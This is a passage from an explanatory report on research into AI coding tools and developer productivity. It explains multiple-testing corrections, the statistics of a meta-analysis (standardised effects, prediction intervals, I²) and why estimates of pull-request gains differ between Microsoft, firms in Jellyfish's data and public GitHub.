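The comparison group is also unusual, because it consists of people whose profiles contained the search terms for another reason, such as a complaint that companies are "deaf and blind". The researchers did not match them to the other group by activity. None of the specific conditions in the final sample was a motor impairment, so the study can't separately test the most obvious benefit, less typing.

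### Why testing many groups produces false findings

Sesari and colleagues tested two measures in eight groups, including the comparison group, which makes 16 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, if nothing had really changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be:

1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%

They therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues did for their comparisons by career stage and time at the company. It limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. With 16 tests, the procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% × 1/16, or about 0.3%, the next with 5% × 2/16, and so on. It treats as significant the last result whose p-value falls below its limit and all those ranked before it.

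A significant change in one group and an insignificant change in another don't show that the groups differ. People who called themselves disabled changed significantly more lines of code than before, and the comparison group didn't, but the test across all the groups found no clear difference (p = 0.17). Similarly, the insignificant result for early-career developers in the study by Daniotti et al. doesn't prove that they gained nothing.

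A correction for multiple testing accounts only for the tests that researchers include in it. If an analyst tries five thresholds and corrects only the one result reported, the correction doesn't account for the other four. It also doesn't fix a biased comparison. New engineers at Microsoft may merge more pull requests because they are learning their jobs, and this could explain their gain even if researchers had tested no other group.

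## Why pooled estimates vary so widely

AI's effect on productivity differs between developers and tasks, so it also differs between studies, which each cover a different mix of both. A meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues combined 16 estimates from 14 studies into one average, a moderate gain of 0.33 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.58). But the effect varies so much between studies that this average is a poor guide to what will happen at any one company.

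### What an effect of 0.33 means

The 14 studies don't share a unit. Nine measured the time people took to finish a task, four counted commits and one counted lines of code. To combine them, Maier and colleagues divided each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome:

standardised effect = difference between the averages with and without AI ÷ standard deviation

They then made a small correction for studies with few participants, which gives a measure called Hedges' g. A positive number means a gain, whether more commits or less time spent.

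An effect of 0.33 is therefore a third of a standard deviation, not a 33% gain. The equivalent percentage gain depends on how much the outcome varies. The first two rows of the table use invented figures, and the third uses figures for Microsoft's developers from before the experiment with early Copilot.

| Outcome | Average | Standard deviation | Change of 0.33 standard deviations | As a percentage |
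|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task on which people's times are similar | 10 hours | 2 hours | 0.66 hours | 7% less time |
| Task on which people's times vary more | 10 hours | 4 hours | 1.32 hours | 13% less time |
| Pull requests a week | 0.86 | 1.49 | 0.49 | 57% more |

Similarly, a tool that saves an hour on a 10-hour task has an effect of 0.5 in the first row and 0.25 in the second. Giving everyone the same task reduces the spread in their times, so a laboratory trial can produce a larger standardised effect than a study of ordinary work, even if the tool saves the same proportion of time in both.

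Some studies of ordinary work also reported only one standard deviation, calculated across all projects and months. That figure includes the lasting differences between busy and quiet projects, and Maier and colleagues note that dividing by it makes the effect look smaller.

### Laboratories, companies and open source

The average effect was large in laboratories and close to zero in open-source projects. The last two columns come from the researchers' list of studies.

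| Setting | Estimates | Average effect | p-value | Outcomes | Rated at higher risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | below 0.001 | 7 task times | 7 of 7 |
| Company | 4 | 0.19 | 0.448 | 1 task time, 2 commits, 1 lines of code | 2 of 4 |
| Open source | 5 | 0.01 | 0.975 | 1 task time, 4 commits | 1 of 5 |

The averages for companies and open source can't be distinguished from zero, but AI may still have had an effect there. The p-value for companies implies a confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, which includes effects nearly as large as the laboratory average.

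Simpler tasks may explain the larger gains in laboratories, but the laboratory studies also differ in other ways. All seven measured time, while only two of the other nine estimates did. All seven also had a higher risk of bias, for instance because people did one task with AI and another without it, and the analysis did not account for what they had learned from the first task.

Across all settings, the lower-risk estimates average 0.08 and the higher-risk ones 0.50, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.089). None of the lower-risk estimates comes from a laboratory, so the data can't show whether laboratory gains are larger because the tasks are simpler or because the studies are weaker.

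Two laboratory trials, one of them with beginner programmers, influence the pooled effect most. Leaving out either one lowers it to as little as 0.24, which is still statistically significant.

### The range of effects in new settings

Study results would differ by chance even if AI had the same effect everywhere. The between-study variance is an estimate of how much the true effects differ after accounting for chance. Maier and colleagues put it at 0.22, so the standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.47 (√0.22), which is larger than the average effect.

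This makes it possible to estimate a range for the effect in a new setting, called a prediction interval:

0.33 ± 2.145 × √(0.22 + 0.13²) ≈ −0.7 to 1.4

Here 0.13 is the standard error of the average. The multiplier 2.145 comes from the t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom (the number of estimates minus two). It is larger than the usual 1.96, which widens the range to allow for the small number of studies. So in the next setting, AI could cause anything from a substantial loss to a very large gain. On the same assumptions, about three-quarters of new settings would see some gain.

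The confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58 is a range for the average effect, although Maier and colleagues describe their confidence intervals as the expected range of true effects. A prediction interval describes how effects vary, and Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) recommend it for this purpose in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of a standard handbook for medical reviews.

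Knowing the setting hardly narrows the range. According to Maier and colleagues, setting explains about 36% of the between-study variance, leaving about 0.14 unexplained. For a new company, the same calculation, starting from the company average of 0.19, gives a range of about −0.8 to 1.2.

### How much of the variation is real

Maier and colleagues also report an I² of 99%. I² is the share of the variation between estimates that comes from real differences rather than chance. Researchers usually calculate it from a statistic called Q, which grows as the estimates move further apart relative to their standard errors. Q would be about 15 here if AI had the same effect everywhere, but it is 206.06:

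I² = (206.06 − 15) ÷ 206.06 ≈ 93%

The reported 99% isn't a mistake. Maier and colleagues used metafor, a software package for meta-analysis, which uses a different formula:

I² = between-study variance ÷ (between-study variance + typical sampling variance)

Sampling variance is the part of the variation in estimates that is due to chance. In *Differences in I^2 estimation between meta and metafor packages*, Viechtbauer (2019), who wrote metafor, confirms that it departs from the usual I² formula by default and argues that there is no single right way to calculate I².

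An increase from 93% to 99% raises the between-study variance from about 13 times the typical sampling variance to 99 times. Both formulas use the same typical sampling variance, so the usual one implies a between-study variance of roughly 0.03 instead of 0.22, which would make the prediction interval much narrower.

The two methods disagree because they give studies different weights. Q is dominated by the most precise estimates, while the method Maier and colleagues used treats precise and imprecise estimates almost equally:

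weight = 1 ÷ (between-study variance + standard error²)

With a between-study variance of 0.22, an estimate with a standard error of 0.05 gets a weight of 4.5, and one with a standard error of 0.3 gets 3.2. The more precise estimate counts only 1.4 times as much, although it would normally require 36 times as many people. This weighting is reasonable if the true effects differ between settings, since a huge study of one setting provides little information about the others. But the range from −0.7 to 1.4 depends on this method and is uncertain.

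Near-equal weights also make the average depend on how many studies researchers have run in each setting. The average includes seven estimates from laboratories, four from companies and five from open source. Weighting each setting's result by its number of estimates gives 0.37, close to the published 0.33. With two laboratory estimates and seven from each of the other settings, the average would have been 0.18, even if the effect in each setting had stayed the same.

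### Whether better models have raised the gains

Maier and colleagues also added the studies one by one in order of publication and recalculated the average each time. The average settled at about 0.33 and did not rise as AI models improved. They suggest that the main source of productivity gains may be neither more capable models nor greater skill in using AI.

This analysis can't support that conclusion, partly because a running average changes slowly. If the first 12 estimates averaged 0.3 and the next four averaged 0.6, the running average would rise only to 0.375, even though the effect had doubled.

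Publication dates are also a poor guide to which tools people used. Six of the 16 estimates are for Copilot when it ran on GPT-3, an early language model, and one of those comes from a study published in 2025. Only two are for Cursor, and the search for studies ended in December 2025, too early to include research on the command-line agents of 2026. Maier and colleagues planned to compare models directly but didn't, partly because several studies didn't report which model they used.

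Study settings also changed over time. All three studies published before 2024 took place in laboratories, while three of the most recent covered open-source projects. Effects were larger in laboratories, so this shift would tend to lower the newer results and could have hidden an improvement in the tools.

Studies that apply one method to several generations of tools allow a fairer comparison. Demirer and colleagues found that developers on GitHub opened 11% more pull requests with autocomplete and 65% more with interactive agents. In the August version of their study, Chen and Stratton estimated a 5% rise after firms adopted the older assistants, which could be due to chance, and a 23% rise after they adopted agents. However, agents differ from autocomplete in more than the underlying model, and the people who adopted agents may differ from those who adopted autocomplete.

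This problem is much smaller for the early adopters of Claude Code, because the people and the product stayed the same when Anthropic released a better model. Their gain rose after the release. Demirer and colleagues found no such rise among developers who adopted autocomplete soon after its 2022 launch, during months when its model did not change. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that better models raise output, at least when output means commits.

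### Three estimates for pull requests

Estimates can differ widely even when they all concern pull requests and recent tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a rise of 24% at Microsoft, and Chen and Stratton found 23% across the firms in Jellyfish's data. On public GitHub, the estimates by Demirer and colleagues add up to a rise of 148%.

| | Microsoft | Jellyfish's firms | Public GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
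| Who counts as an adopter | Active engineers who used the tools | Everyone at a firm that adopted them | Individual developers who used them |
| Tools being measured | Command-line agents | Agents | Autocomplete and two kinds of agent, added together |
| Pull requests counted | Merged within 28 days | Submitted for review | Opened in public projects |
| Control group | Colleagues who used neither command-line agent | Firms that adopted later or not at all | Similar developers one year earlier |

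The GitHub figure adds the effect on people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to the effects on people who adopted agents in 2025, so Demirer and colleagues never observed anyone going from no AI to all three kinds of tool. Microsoft's 24% is only the effect of adding command-line agents to older AI tools, so the closest GitHub figure is the 65% for interactive agents.

How researchers average their results explains more of the gap. Demirer and colleagues averaged developers' individual percentage changes, which tend to be largest among the least active. Murphy-Hill and colleagues excluded the least active engineers and measured the group's average output.

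The figures for commits show how much this can matter. If one typical developer from each of the four activity groups on GitHub used interactive agents, their combined output would rise 70%, from 26.8 commits a week to 45.5, whereas the published average increase is 109%. If pull requests followed the same pattern, the 65% increase would fall to about 42%.

The difference between public and private code could easily explain the rest of the gap. Suppose a developer opens two pull requests a month in public projects and eight in private ones. With an agent, she opens five in public projects and nine in private ones. Her public count rises to 2.5 times what it was, but her total rises by only 40%. Studies of a company's own records avoid this problem, though they miss whatever its developers do elsewhere.

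Demirer and colleagues also counted each pull request when it was opened. Autonomous agents open their own pull requests, so an attempt that the developer later abandons would raise the GitHub figure but not Microsoft's.

Chen and Stratton's estimate is an average over whole firms, including engineers who don't use the new tools. If half the engineers use an agent and each submits 46% more pull requests, the firm's total rises by 23%. Chen and Stratton think this is probably why their estimates are lower than most. One advantage of using a firm's total is that it accounts for any work colleagues don't do because they are busy reviewing. At Microsoft, the same loss would have lowered the control group's output and made the agents' effect look larger.

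Developers in a control group may also use AI without the researchers knowing. If adopters merge 13 pull requests and the control group would merge 10 without AI, the effect is 30%. If private use of AI raises the control group to 11, the effect appears to be 18%. Demirer and colleagues reduced this risk by taking their control group from a year earlier, but their estimate includes anything else that made developers more active over that year. Private use is more likely to affect Chen and Stratton's comparison, since engineers may start using an agent before their firm buys one.

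The choice of product can't explain most of these differences. People on GitHub who adopted Claude Code opened 146% more pull requests, while Microsoft's engineers merged 11% more in weeks when they used it.

The near-identical figures for Microsoft and Jellyfish's firms are therefore mostly a coincidence. Murphy-Hill and colleagues list other studies with direct records of AI use, and the estimates for merged pull requests in those studies range from a few per cent to over 60%.

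### What a productivity figure must state

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* covers much of the same research as Maier and colleagues, but its reviewers decided that a statistical meta-analysis wasn't yet feasible. The 45 papers they reviewed used 187 different measures, and a typical paper used only about five. Even "task completion time" could mean minutes or a rating on a scale.

The reviewers instead counted how many results were positive, which avoids converting everything to one unit but ignores the size of each effect. The share of positive results also depends on the type of measure, at 71% for people's perceptions and 55% for objective measures.

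They also found 44 factors that researchers thought might have influenced the results, such as experience with the tool. Only six appeared in more than one paper, and 21 came from METR's first trial alone. Maier and colleagues also faced missing information. They excluded 29 reports that lacked the necessary statistics, and none of the researchers they contacted supplied them.

To interpret a productivity figure, readers need to know six things about it, as well as its margin of error. The table uses Microsoft's 24% figure as an example.

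| What to state | For Microsoft's 24% | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in the versions available in early 2026 | A better model or a more autonomous tool may have a different effect |
| People | Engineers who used either tool in the first week and had recently merged at least two pull requests | Less active or less willing developers may gain more or less |
| Tasks | Ordinary work, which engineers could change once they had the tools | Developers may take on work they would otherwise have skipped |
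| Outcome | Pull requests merged within 28 days, per person per day | More merged changes may not mean more finished software |
| Comparison | Output predicted from colleagues who used neither tool but had older AI tools | The same tool may add more where developers have no AI |
| Period | 5 January to 29 April 2026 | Gains may fade or grow after the first few months |
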